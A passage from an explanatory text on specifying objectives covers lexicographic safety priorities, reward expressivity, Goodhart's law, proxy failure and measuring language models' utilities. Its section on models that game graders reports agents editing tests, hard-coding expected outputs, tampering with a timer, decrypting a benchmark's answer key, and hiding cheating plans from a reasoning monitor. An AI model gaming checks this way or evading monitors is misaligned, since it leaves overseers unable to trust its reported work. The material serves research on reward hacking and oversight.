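If the state includes the first reward, an ordinary reward can produce this policy. It can't reproduce the agent's whole ranking, because a variance penalty violates independence. The agent prefers a certain return of 2 to a certain return of 1, but it prefers a coin toss between 1 and 0, which scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, to a coin toss between 2 and 0, which scores 1 − 3 × 1 = −2.

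### Constraints and strict priorities

A designer can maximize one expected total while keeping another within a limit, rather than combining everything into one reward. For example, a company might maximize expected deliveries while allowing an average of at most one near miss a day.

| Plan | Deliveries a day | Near misses a day | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful driving | 8 | 1 | Yes |
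| Fast driving | 10 | 2 | No |
| Coin toss: careful driving or staying parked | 4 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Coin toss: fast driving or staying parked | 5 | 1 | Yes |

The company prefers careful driving to fast driving, but its preference reverses when a coin toss might keep the robot parked instead, which violates independence. The limit also violates continuity. A plan with seven deliveries and one near miss ranks between careful and fast driving, but no mixture of the two is exactly as good, because any chance of fast driving breaks the limit. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example to show that their theorem doesn't cover constrained goals. Limits on averages are common in regulation, though, and a company may have to obey one even if it reflects nobody's preferences.

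Of the four classical conditions, strict priorities violate only continuity. In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved that preferences meeting the other three have a utility that is a list of numbers, compared lexicographically. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to rewards and adds a condition called Safety First. Under this condition, a lottery with any chance, however small, of a particular unsafe outcome is worse than any lottery without that outcome.

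Two numbers are then enough to rank the options: minus the probability of the unsafe outcome, and the expected utility with the unsafe outcome counted as 0. The agent compares expected utilities only if the probabilities are equal. When the preferences are also memoryless, the agent can calculate both numbers step by step. For example, if a step earns 5 and there is a 0.1 chance of an accident later, the step adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the expected utility.

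Suppose a robot has three options. Crossing a bridge has a utility of 10 and a 0.2% chance of an accident, taking the road has a utility of 8 and a 0.1% chance, and staying at the depot has a utility of 0 and no risk. Penalizing accidents, limiting their probability and giving strict priority to avoiding them can each lead to a different choice.

| Objective | Choice |
|---|---|
| Utility minus 1,000 × the probability of an accident | Bridge (10 − 2 = 8, against 7 for the road) |
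| Highest utility with at most a 0.1% chance of an accident | Road |
| Lowest chance of an accident, then highest utility | Depot |

Strict priorities have a technical advantage over constraints. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with enough discounting, there is a policy that never randomizes and is best from every starting state, as there is with ordinary rewards. With constraints, the best policy may have to randomize and may depend on where the agent starts. For example, if careful driving were impossible, the company's best plan would be to toss a coin to choose between driving fast and staying parked.

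But a robot with strict priorities will give up any number of deliveries for the smallest reduction in risk, so if all driving carries some risk, it will never leave the depot. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that such objectives suit only cases where goals can't be traded off, which may be uncommon.

### Choosing a form for the objective

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. One way counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The table gives some of the paper's results, with robot examples. "Ordinary rewards" are Markov rewards with a fixed discount below 1.

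| Form of objective | A goal it can express but ordinary rewards can't | A goal it can't express |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine: rewards that also depend on a finite memory | Show different colours at the depot and the door | Deliver eventually, however long it takes |
| Temporal logic: the probability that a statement about the whole history is true | Deliver eventually, however long it takes | On time is better than late, and late is better than lost, when each route's result is certain |
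| Long-run average reward | Deliver regularly in the long run, however long it takes to start | Deliver the first parcel quickly |
| Any score for each whole history, averaged | Show different colours at the depot and the door | Have at least a 50% chance of delivering, with no credit for a higher chance |
| Any function of several expected returns | Have at least a 50% chance of delivering, with no credit for a higher chance | Some strict priorities |

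The goal "deliver eventually" can't be written as an ordinary reward, because a tiny change in a robot's policy can make the difference between complete failure and full success. A robot that never sets off fails, while one that sets off with a probability of one in a million each minute will eventually deliver. With ordinary rewards, a tiny change in policy can make only a tiny difference to the expected return. Temporal logic can express the goal, but each history either satisfies the statement or doesn't, so the objective can't assign three different values to three outcomes that are each certain.

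An average score over whole histories can express every goal that meets the classical conditions. It can't express the target of a 50% chance of delivery, because if delivering raises the score, a higher chance of delivery always raises the average, even above 50%. A target for a probability violates independence, which is one of the classical conditions.

The most expressive forms are hard to use. To distinguish every pair of policies that behave differently, a function of several expected returns may need a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. With 100 states and four actions, that means 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 reward functions. Subramani and colleagues suspect that nobody can optimize the most expressive forms efficiently in general, and recommend choosing a form that suits the task.

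Their comparison covers only policies that choose actions from the current state, and it keeps the discount fixed. Bowling and colleagues' rewards allow the discount to vary, so they can express some goals classed as inexpressible in that comparison. For example, a reward of 1 for delivering, with a discount of 1 before delivery and 0 afterwards, represents "deliver eventually".

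## Why does optimising a measure fail to produce what it was meant to measure?

A reward can have the right mathematical form and still reward the wrong thing. For example, a delivery company wants satisfied customers, but its robot's sensors record only arrival times and completed deliveries, so the designer builds the reward from those. These are proxy measures, which stand in for customer satisfaction. Choosing a proxy is a different problem from maximising it, and if the proxy is badly chosen, maximising it successfully can cause harm.

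### Choosing a criterion

Before 1947, military planners rarely stated their overall goal as a number. According to Dantzig's 2002 recollection, *Linear Programming*, this was because they couldn't have used such a goal. There are 70! ways to assign 70 people to 70 jobs, which is more than 10¹⁰⁰, so nobody could compare them all. Those in charge instead narrowed the choice with ground rules, without specifying what the plan was meant to maximize.

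George Dantzig, a mathematician who advised the US Air Force, replaced the ground rules with an explicit objective function and found a practical way to optimize it. (According to a 2024 biographical memoir from the National Academy of Sciences, he should not be credited with the concept itself.) Once planners could optimize a function, choosing the right one mattered much more.

During the Second World War, Britain put anti-aircraft guns on merchant ships at considerable expense, but the gunners shot down the attacking plane in only about 4% of attacks. The guns seemed nearly useless by that measure because it left out their purpose, which was to protect the ships, and a plane under fire may miss. Naval Gazing's *OR in the Atlantic* (2018), a history of operations research in the Battle of the Atlantic, reports that in level bombing attacks, firing the guns reduced a ship's chance of being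 sunk from 25% to 10%.

The second measure was better, but the comparison was observational. Surprise may have kept some ships from firing and also made them easier to sink for other reasons. Analysts estimated that the guns were worth their cost if they cut the chance of sinking by more than a factor of 2. The observed factor was 2.5, so a moderate bias could have changed the conclusion.

Analysts also needed a common measure to decide where to send aircraft. In late 1942, 100 flights over the Bay of Biscay sank about half a submarine, while 100 flights escorting convoys saved about three ships. A submarine sank about eight ships before it was lost, and replacing it took about six months, in which the lost submarine would have sunk about six more. Counting the submarines they delayed, the Bay patrols saved four or five ships per 100 flights. Bombing submarine bases saved about one. Escorting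 only threatened convoys saved about 30, but that required knowing which ones they were.

In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953), the economist Charles Hitch complained that researchers tended to adopt the first plausible criterion that came to mind. Using the wrong criterion, he wrote, is "equivalent to answering the wrong questions". In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (1956), he added that in his experience results were far more sensitive to the criterion than to the mathematical model, which researchers debated at length.

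Hitch's example was a proposal to judge a convoy's escorts by the probability that they keep enemy submarines from getting through. The best way to maximise this probability is probably to leave every ship in harbour. If we rule that out, the next answer is to put a very dense screen of escorts around each convoy, which leaves too few escorts for many convoys to sail. We could add another constraint, but Hitch warned against criteria that need repeated constraints to stop them giving absurd answers. The criterion should instead be consistent with the escorts' purpose, which is to get more cargo across the Atlantic.

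A criterion can suit one department and harm the whole organization. Suppose a delivery company judges its dispatchers by transport cost per parcel. Each trip by a delivery robot costs $8, so sending it out with four parcels instead of two cuts that cost from $4 to $2. But waiting for four parcels raises the share that arrive late from 5% to 30%, and the company pays a $10 refund for each late one. The total cost per parcel, including refunds, rises from $4.50 to $5, even though the transport cost has halved.

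No department can calculate its effect on everything the company cares about. McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, therefore describes criteria as "proximate indicators" of what we would really like to maximize. He gives the example of a motorcycle policeman who is catching up with a speeding car and judges his own speed by the gap between them. When the car suddenly accelerates, he concludes that his motorcycle has stopped and gets off to see what is wrong.

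### Measuring something nobody can observe

Many of the qualities that designers care about can't be observed directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness, a patient's need for care or a defendant's risk of committing another crime. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call such a quality a construct. To put a number on a construct, we need a measurement model, which describes how the construct relates to things we can observe.

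Even measuring height requires a simple model. If *h* is a person's true height, the *n*th measurement is

*ĥₙ* = *h* + *εₙ*,

where *εₙ* is an error. If the errors average zero, the mean of many independent measurements approaches *h*. But if the heights come from dating websites, the errors don't average zero, because people exaggerate, and men do so more than women. Collecting more profiles then gives a more precise wrong answer.

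For a construct, the assumptions are harder to check. Some US health systems wanted to give extra help to the patients with the greatest needs, and their software used predicted costs of care as a measure of need. Patients with less access to care cost less even when they are equally ill, so the software could have predicted costs perfectly and still chosen the wrong patients. In the US, patients with less access are more often Black, and Jacobs and Wallach report that in one such health system only 18% of the patients selected for help were Black.

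Jacobs and Wallach recommend testing a measure's reliability and its validity. A reliable measure gives similar results when the thing it is meant to measure hasn't changed. A model based on students' test results gave a New York teacher with 26 years of experience a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system added up each claimant's wages over a month that began when they applied. Someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, so the same income gave different results depending on the date of the claim.

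Validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects.

| Aspect | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the scores look plausible? | A teacher's score jumps from 6 to 96 |
| Content | Does the measure cover everything relevant and nothing else? | Arrests miss many crimes and include innocent people |
| Convergent | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | A teacher with excellent reviews from colleagues and parents scores badly |
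| Discriminant | Does it vary with something it shouldn't? | Predicted care costs vary with race in ways that needs don't |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that weren't used to calculate it? | Black and white patients with equal predicted costs aren't equally healthy |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what we already know about the construct? | Students from wealthy families are healthy although their low incomes suggest low status |
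| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers teach to the test |

Agreement between two measures doesn't show that either is accurate if both have the same flaw. Two models that predict crime from arrest records may agree closely because both reflect where the police patrol.

The last row matters most for an agent that optimizes a measure. Test scores might be a fair guide to teaching while nobody's job depends on them. Once schools use the scores to dismiss teachers, teachers have a reason to raise them by drilling students in test questions, and the scores become a worse guide. An engineer who checks a proxy against old records may miss this problem, because the records date from before anyone tried to maximize the proxy.

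### Four ways a proxy fails

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens, which often occur together. The examples here are from a delivery company.

- Regressional: choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors. The robot with the best ratings this month is good, but probably not as good as its ratings.
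- Extremal: optimization leads to unusual cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Customers like faster robots, but not robots that race down the pavement.
- Causal: changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Satisfied customers often chat with the robot, so the company makes it start conversations, which leaves them no more satisfied.
- Adversarial: someone with different goals exploits the proxy. A contractor paid per delivery marks parcels as delivered while they are still in the van.

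Selection on a noisy score shows how the first two differ. Suppose a company tests many versions of its robot's software and keeps the one with the highest score. True quality follows a normal distribution with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 6. The score is the true quality plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 8, so scores have a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10. The expected quality of a version that scores *s* is

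70 + (36/100) × (*s* − 70),

because quality accounts for 36 of the 100 units of variance. The best of 100 versions scores about 95 on average, but its expected quality is only 79.

Now suppose that one version in 1,000 triggers a fault in the logging system that gives it a score of 1,000. The table shows the expected quality of the winner if there is no fault, if the fault is unrelated to quality, and if it occurs only in versions that lose parcels and have a quality of 20.

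| Versions tested | No fault | Fault unrelated to quality | Fault in very bad versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.0 |
| 100 | 79.0 | 78.2 | 73.4 |
| 1,000 | 81.7 | 74.3 | 42.7 |
| 10,000 | 83.9 | 70.0 | 20.0 |

Testing more versions is always worthwhile when the only errors are normal ones, although the winner's score increasingly overstates its quality. The fault makes testing 10,000 versions no better than picking one at random, or far worse. A company that tested ten versions would probably never see the fault.

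El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of optimising a measure depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when optimising too far is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. The law is more likely to hold when the gaps are long-tailed, meaning that extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution. This is a problem for engineers because they learn little about rare, extreme errors from ordinary testing.

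Regressional errors are the easiest to correct. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares them to choosing basketball players by height alone, and suggests using Bayes' rule to estimate the goal from the proxy, as the formula above does. The correction can change which version is chosen when some scores are more reliable than others. A version that scores 90 in a short test has an expected quality of 77.2, while one that scores 80 in a longer test, with an error of only 2, has an expected quality of 79 and is the better choice. But the correction needs a model of the errors, and if that model assumed they were normally distributed, the score of 1,000 would imply extremely high quality.

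### Leaving out something that matters

A proxy can be free of random error and still omit something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a designer who values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, and the agent's objective includes only some of them. The paper gives conditions under which an agent that keeps optimising any such objective eventually makes the designer's utility arbitrarily low.

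Suppose a robot has ten units of computing power to divide between speed and courtesy to pedestrians. The designer's utility is ln(speed) + ln(courtesy), but the robot's reward counts only speed.

| Speed | Courtesy | Unused | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 0 | −2.3 |

The robot first uses the spare computing power to increase speed, which helps the designer. It then diverts computing power from courtesy to speed. As it does so, the designer gains less utility from each further unit of speed and loses more from each further reduction in courtesy. The designer's utility falls without limit as courtesy approaches zero.

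The harm depends on the assumptions. If the designer's utility were the sum of speed and courtesy, moving power from one to the other would do no damage. If the law guaranteed a minimum of courtesy, the loss would be limited. If speed and courtesy didn't compete for resources, the robot would have no reason to reduce courtesy. The result therefore applies poorly to a vacuum cleaner in one room, but it is a more serious concern for an agent that can shift resources between many things people value.

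Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to do better. The first is to require the agent to keep the omitted attributes at their current levels, which makes the robot in the example stop at the second row. But the designer must then know which attributes to protect, and working that out is much of the problem. The second is to let the designer keep updating the objective, which works only if the designer notices the loss of courtesy in time.

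### Checking a reward before using it

Some errors in a reward function can be found by inspecting it before any training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox et al., 2021) proposes eight checks and applies them to published reward functions for self-driving cars. The checks include whether the reward function ranks a parked car above a crashed one, and whether the car could collect reward through a loophole.

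Another check uses the standard gamble to find out how much risk a reward makes worthwhile. Suppose a reward gives 100 for completing a 10 km trip, −50 for crashing halfway and 0 for staying parked. If *q* is the probability of a crash, driving is as good as staying parked when

100(1 − *q*) − 50*q* = 0,

so *q* is 2/3. A car with this crash rate drives an average of (1/3) × 10 + (2/3) × 5 ≈ 6.7 km per trip, or 10 km per crash. A car that maximizes this reward will therefore prefer driving to parking as long as it can go more than 10 km between crashes.

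We can also calculate the penalty from a crash rate. With the same trips, driving and parking are equally good at one crash every *K* kilometres if the penalty is 10*K* − 50. If the designers want the car to stay parked unless it can drive 500,000 km between crashes, the penalty has to be about 5 million, which few people would guess from the reward for a completed trip.

Even under the strictest of the published rewards that Knox and co-authors could test in this way, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17 and still count as acceptable.

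These rewards came from research papers and were mostly tested in simulation, so the result doesn't mean that cars on the road are this dangerous. A designer may also have a practical reason for a small penalty, because a learner that crashes constantly at first and loses 5 million each time may learn only to stay parked. But a reward that helps a car learn is the wrong standard for deciding whether it is ready for traffic, so the designer needs a separate performance measure for that.

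### When tests stand for good code

Programmers use automated tests to check whether code works, so developers of AI coding agents can use passing tests as a proxy for good code. SWE-bench Verified, for years the best-known benchmark to use this proxy, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects. An agent counts as solving a problem if its change to the project's code passes tests that it isn't shown.

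In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that 59.4% had tests that could reject a correct solution. Some tests required a particular way of writing the code, and others checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. The rate for the whole benchmark may differ, because the audit targeted suspicious problems. But 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems have these flawed tests, so any model that scores above 83.6% must have passed some of them.

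A model that passed the tests might have done so by luck or because it remembered the answer. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training. In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the benchmark lacked content validity because its tests required things that good code doesn't need. It also lacked discriminant validity because the score partly measured memory.

Tests can also accept bad code. METR, which evaluates AI models, asked maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, to review AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. In March 2026 it reported that they would have rejected about half, even after it adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The changes came from 2024 and 2025 models, so the share may differ for current ones. In October 2026 Cognition, which makes coding agents, launched FrontierCode 2.0, which uses whether a project's maintainer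 would merge the change as its standard. This is closer to the goal than passing tests.

### Models that game their graders

A flawed measure does more damage when the agent can look for its flaws. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a failure that requires no intent by the agent. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper describes models of the time as too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, but says this could change.

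In June 2025, METR reported that in its tests, OpenAI's model o3 exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks (30%), but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at a broader set of software tasks (0.7%). In one research task, o3 had to make a program run faster. Instead, it found the correct answer that the grader had already calculated, returned that, and interfered with the timer. The model could see the scoring code in the research tasks, which probably explains much of the difference.

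It can be hard to tell an exploit from an unusual solution. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini avoided this problem by changing the tests so that they contradicted the instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so every pass is a violation. On one version, based on problems from SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognized the test's input and gave the expected output.

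The 76% shows that a model can have a high pass rate while completely failing to follow its instructions. It doesn't estimate how often GPT-5 cheated for its users, because this setting encourages cheating more than ordinary work does by making it the only way to pass.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported another kind of shortcut on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. On 2 of the 1,266 questions, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was being tested, identified the test, and found and decrypted the answer key. Nobody had forbidden this, and it barely affected the overall score. But the test's designers had encrypted the answers to keep them out of training data, and hadn't planned for a model that would look for the answers and decrypt them.

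### Testing and limiting the objective

Sensitivity analysis checks whether a decision depends on uncertain numbers. In the earlier comparison of routes by time, energy and damage, the main road ranked first with a weight of 0.4 on damage. If we keep the weight on energy at 0.2 and vary the other two, the main road stays first as long as the weight on damage is between about 0.33 and 0.58. A company unsure whether that weight should be 0.35 or 0.5 therefore doesn't need to choose between them. But varying the weights can't show the effect of an attribute missing from the list, such as pedestrian safety.

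An agent can also treat its objective as uncertain. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) suggests that an agent should treat a reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose the designer of a delivery robot considered only roads and grass, and the robot comes to wet concrete. Crossing it would save five steps, each of which lowers the total reward by 1. A robot that takes the reward literally will cross, because the reward includes no penalty for wet concrete.

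A robot that treats the reward as evidence of what its designer wants will infer that the designer never thought about wet concrete. If it sees a 10% chance that crossing is as bad as losing 100 points, the expected loss is 10 points, so it goes around. This works only if the robot considers the possibility that someone might mind footprints in the concrete. Uncertainty about other matters won't help. And a robot that treats everything new as a risk will rarely deliver anything.

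A third approach is to optimize less. In the software example, choosing the best of 10,000 versions gave an expected quality of 20 when the fault affected only very bad versions. If the company instead picks at random from the top 10% of scores, the chance of a faulty version is about 0.001/0.1 = 1%, and the expected quality is about 75.8. Jessica Taylor proposed this method, called quantilization, in 2016. If we choose at random from the top fraction *q* of some ordinary set of options, the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times the expected harm of choosing at random from the whole set.

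If there is no fault, the company gives up some quality, since the best of 10,000 would have averaged 83.9. The guarantee also depends on the ordinary options being fairly safe. If one random choice in 20 were disastrous, up to half of the choices from the top 10% could be disastrous.

Stopping optimisation early is a simpler limit, but it requires knowing when to stop. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller models to imitate it. As the researchers selected answers more strongly for high scores from the smaller models, the answers' scores from the large model rose and then fell. The researchers could find the peak because they could check the large model's scores at every point. A developer whose real standard is human satisfaction can check it only occasionally, so the peak may pass before the next check.

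### Changing the measure

The analysts who studied the guns on merchant ships fixed their problem by replacing the measure. Designers of AI systems can do the same, but the new measure then becomes a target too. A coding agent trained to satisfy maintainers might learn to write better code, or to write descriptions that make its code look better. Maintainers' time is also scarce, so developers are tempted to have a language model judge the code instead.

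That judge is another measurement model and needs the same checks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that evaluate other models' text. For a code judge, a developer could test reliability by submitting the same change twice. They could also resubmit it with a longer and more confident description, and a higher score would suggest that the judge is partly measuring how the change is presented.

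Adding a check to the reward can also make gaming harder to detect. In 2025 Bowen Baker and co-authors at OpenAI used one model to monitor another's written reasoning for plans to cheat on coding tests. When they penalized the monitored model for such plans during training, it kept cheating but stopped stating its intention. The monitor had been a useful measure until the model was trained against it. Developers therefore have reason to keep some measures out of training and use them only to check whether the others still work.

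The tests themselves can be made harder to exploit. Hiding them nearly eliminated cheating in the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary problems because they could no longer use the tests to find their mistakes. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them was a compromise. It prevented the crudest method of cheating, which was to change the tests, but an agent could still write code to fit the particular cases it had read.

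### Are explicit measures still worth having?

Putting goals into numbers still makes them easier to criticise. People who decide without an explicit measure also follow some standard, as the school board that never calculated a price per life did, but nobody has written it down. The planners' ground rules before 1947 also favoured some results over others, but an outsider could hardly have worked out which. Knox and co-authors could calculate the crash rates at which driving was worthwhile only because the designers had published their rewards.

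There are good reasons to state a measure explicitly, but they don't justify optimising it without limit. People applying a vague rule can use their judgement when it produces an absurd result, whereas an agent that maximises an explicit function will keep following it. Using a number can also discourage criticism. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the makers of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will commit another crime, described its method as "objective", although it rested on choices such as counting arrests as crimes.

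Criticism also has little effect unless someone can act on it. Many of the teachers whose jobs depended on their students' test results had no way to contest their scores. Ziad Obermeyer and co-authors were able to examine the health care software that used patients' costs as a measure of their needs. They calculated in 2019 that correcting the disparity would raise the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health as well as costs.

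## Do language models have utilities that can be measured?

An engineer can inspect a written reward function, but nobody has written down how a language model ranks outcomes. However, a model will usually answer if asked which of two outcomes it prefers, and researchers can fit utilities to its answers much as Thurstone and his successors did with people's. It is less clear what these utilities describe.

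### From answers to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured the preferences of 23 language models in five steps:

1. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%".
2. They showed a model two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B".
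3. They repeated each question, usually ten times, and also swapped the order of the outcomes. The share of answers in favour of an outcome gave the probability that the model would choose it.
4. They fitted Thurstone's model to these probabilities, giving each outcome its own average utility and its own variance. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program chose which ones to ask about, favouring outcomes with similar utilities and few comparisons so far.
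5. They used the utilities to predict choices that they had left out of the fit.

The predictions were more accurate for larger models. Preference cycles also became rarer with size, making up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% expected if a model chose between each pair at random. These results are for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that time.

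Mazeika and colleagues also fitted utilities to lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared each lottery's utility with the average utility of its outcomes. The two were closer in larger models. Thurstone's model doesn't guarantee this agreement, because it makes no assumption about risk. But almost any sensible chooser would rank a lottery between its best and worst outcomes, which already limits how far apart the two can be. Choices like Allais's would be a harder test.

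In another test, the models answered open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated exchange rates between lives in different groups of people. For each group, they fitted a curve *u* = *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *u* is the utility a model assigns to *N* lives. If two groups have the same slope *a* and one curve is higher by *d*, one life in the group with the higher curve is worth e^(*d*/*a*) lives in the other. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and its own well-being above that of a middle-class American.

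The exponential magnifies small errors in the gap between the curves. With a slope of 0.5, a gap of 1.15 gives an exchange rate of 10, while gaps of 0.95 and 1.35 give about 7 and 15. The rate applies only to choices between separate outcomes. If we instead add the two curves to decide how to divide 100 life-saving doses between the countries, and the slopes are equal, the best division is 50 each, whatever the exchange rate. A rate of ten to one therefore doesn't imply that the model would send Japan ten times as much medicine.

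### How much a good fit shows

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that a language model automatically follows a random utility model when it must answer with a single token (a word or part of a word). It calculates a score for each possible token, and the scores of answers A and B determine the probability of each by the Bradley-Terry formula. This holds for any single question, whatever the scores are. Having a utility function is a stronger condition, because an outcome must keep the same score when the alternative changes.

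Cycles are also easy to avoid when the outcomes differ greatly. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (Autenrieth, 2026) applied the same method to GPT-5.1 with 144 descriptions of teaching. For each of 48 principles, one description followed the principle, one was neutral and one went against it. The model's preferences were transitive in 99.78% of sampled triples, and the fitted utilities matched 92.79% of its choices.

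If a model only sorted the descriptions into good, neutral and bad teaching and chose at random within each group, about 97.3% of triples would still be transitive, because a cycle would need three descriptions from the same group. Utilities that recorded only the group would match about 84% of that model's choices. GPT-5.1 did better than this, but its detailed ranking accounts for much less of the 99.78% result than it might appear to.

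### The effect of answer order and wording

Some models always answer "A" (or always "B") to certain questions, regardless of which outcome is listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way to express indifference when a model has to choose. If we average over both orders, such a model counts as choosing each outcome half the time. This averaging made the fitted utilities much better at predicting other choices.

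Averaging would also help if these models had a preference and a separate bias towards one letter, so the improvement doesn't show that they were indifferent. Suppose a model would choose a kayak over a horse 73% of the time if it had no letter bias. With a strong bias towards "A", it might choose the kayak 98% of the time when the kayak is A and 12% when it is B. The average is 55%, which makes a clear preference look like near-indifference.

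Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore estimated the bias as a separate term and found it large in several of their 20 models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that models responded coherently to the economic content of investment portfolios, but often weighted identical portfolios differently when their labels or positions changed.

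Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed similar across seven languages, and when they reworded the questions slightly, added spelling mistakes, changed the labels or put long passages of computer code before the questions. But in every version, the models had to choose between two outcomes.

Larger changes to the question can matter much more. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money in simple games. Most models favoured equal splits, but hiding the social context shifted their choices towards larger payoffs.

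In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and to choose actions in imaginary dilemmas where those values conflict. They also varied the permitted answers. When the models could answer "equal" or "depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. With those answers excluded, the resulting ranking predicted forced choices in the dilemmas much better. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. But when neutral answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they made few definite choices.

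Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive, and took this as a sign that the models' preferences were becoming complete. But a forced choice is weak evidence of completeness, because a model may pick one outcome without ranking it above the other, just as the delivery company might have to choose between lost photographs and a late wheelchair without being able to compare them.

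### Strengthening one feature at a time

A model that prefers a weak whale-protection treaty to some other outcome should also prefer a stronger treaty to that outcome. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this kind of consistency. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and made seven versions of each, with one desirable or undesirable feature getting steadily stronger or weaker from one version to the next. They used one language model to write the versions and another to check that the order was clear.

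Each version was then compared with the same 30 comparison statements, 20 times each. This gave a curve of seven win rates for each pair of outcome and comparison statement. The win rate should never fall as the versions get better. For example, win rates of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 48%, 75% and 90% fail because of the drop from 50% to 48%. The table shows how many of the 3,000 curves passed and how many had a statistically clear trend.

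| Model | Passed, without reasoning | Passed, with reasoning | Clear trend, without reasoning | Clear trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

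When Ajayi and colleagues asked GPT-5.4, without reasoning, to choose between two versions of the same outcome, it picked the better one 99% of the time. Yet most of its curves comparing these versions with other outcomes contained a reversal. Its answers therefore contradicted each other, even though its pairwise choices among the original outcomes might have looked consistent.

Larger models weren't always more consistent. GPT-5.4 Mini passed more often than the larger GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training a small model to imitate a larger one may make its values more coherent, but they didn't test this. Reasoning made five of the six models in the table more consistent, but made GLM-4.5 less so.

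The pass rate is an imperfect measure of coherence, because a flat curve also passes. If the comparison statement is so good that a model chooses it every time, all seven win rates are zero and the curve contains no reversal. All six models showed clear trends less often with reasoning, so part of the apparent gain may come from models that gave the same answer at every step. The test can also be too strict, since a drop of two percentage points counts as much as a complete reversal.

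A less strict test is whether a version's position among the seven helps to predict choices that the researchers left out of the fit. It did for about 95% of the outcomes, on average across 16 model configurations. The models responded to the feature fairly regularly, but not enough to give a consistent ranking. The result was weakest for religion and personal freedom, where the texts that models learn from disagree, and strongest for the protection of life and species.

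### One ordering or several?

Thurstone's model treats inconsistent choices as random variation around one ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had the larger population and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life.

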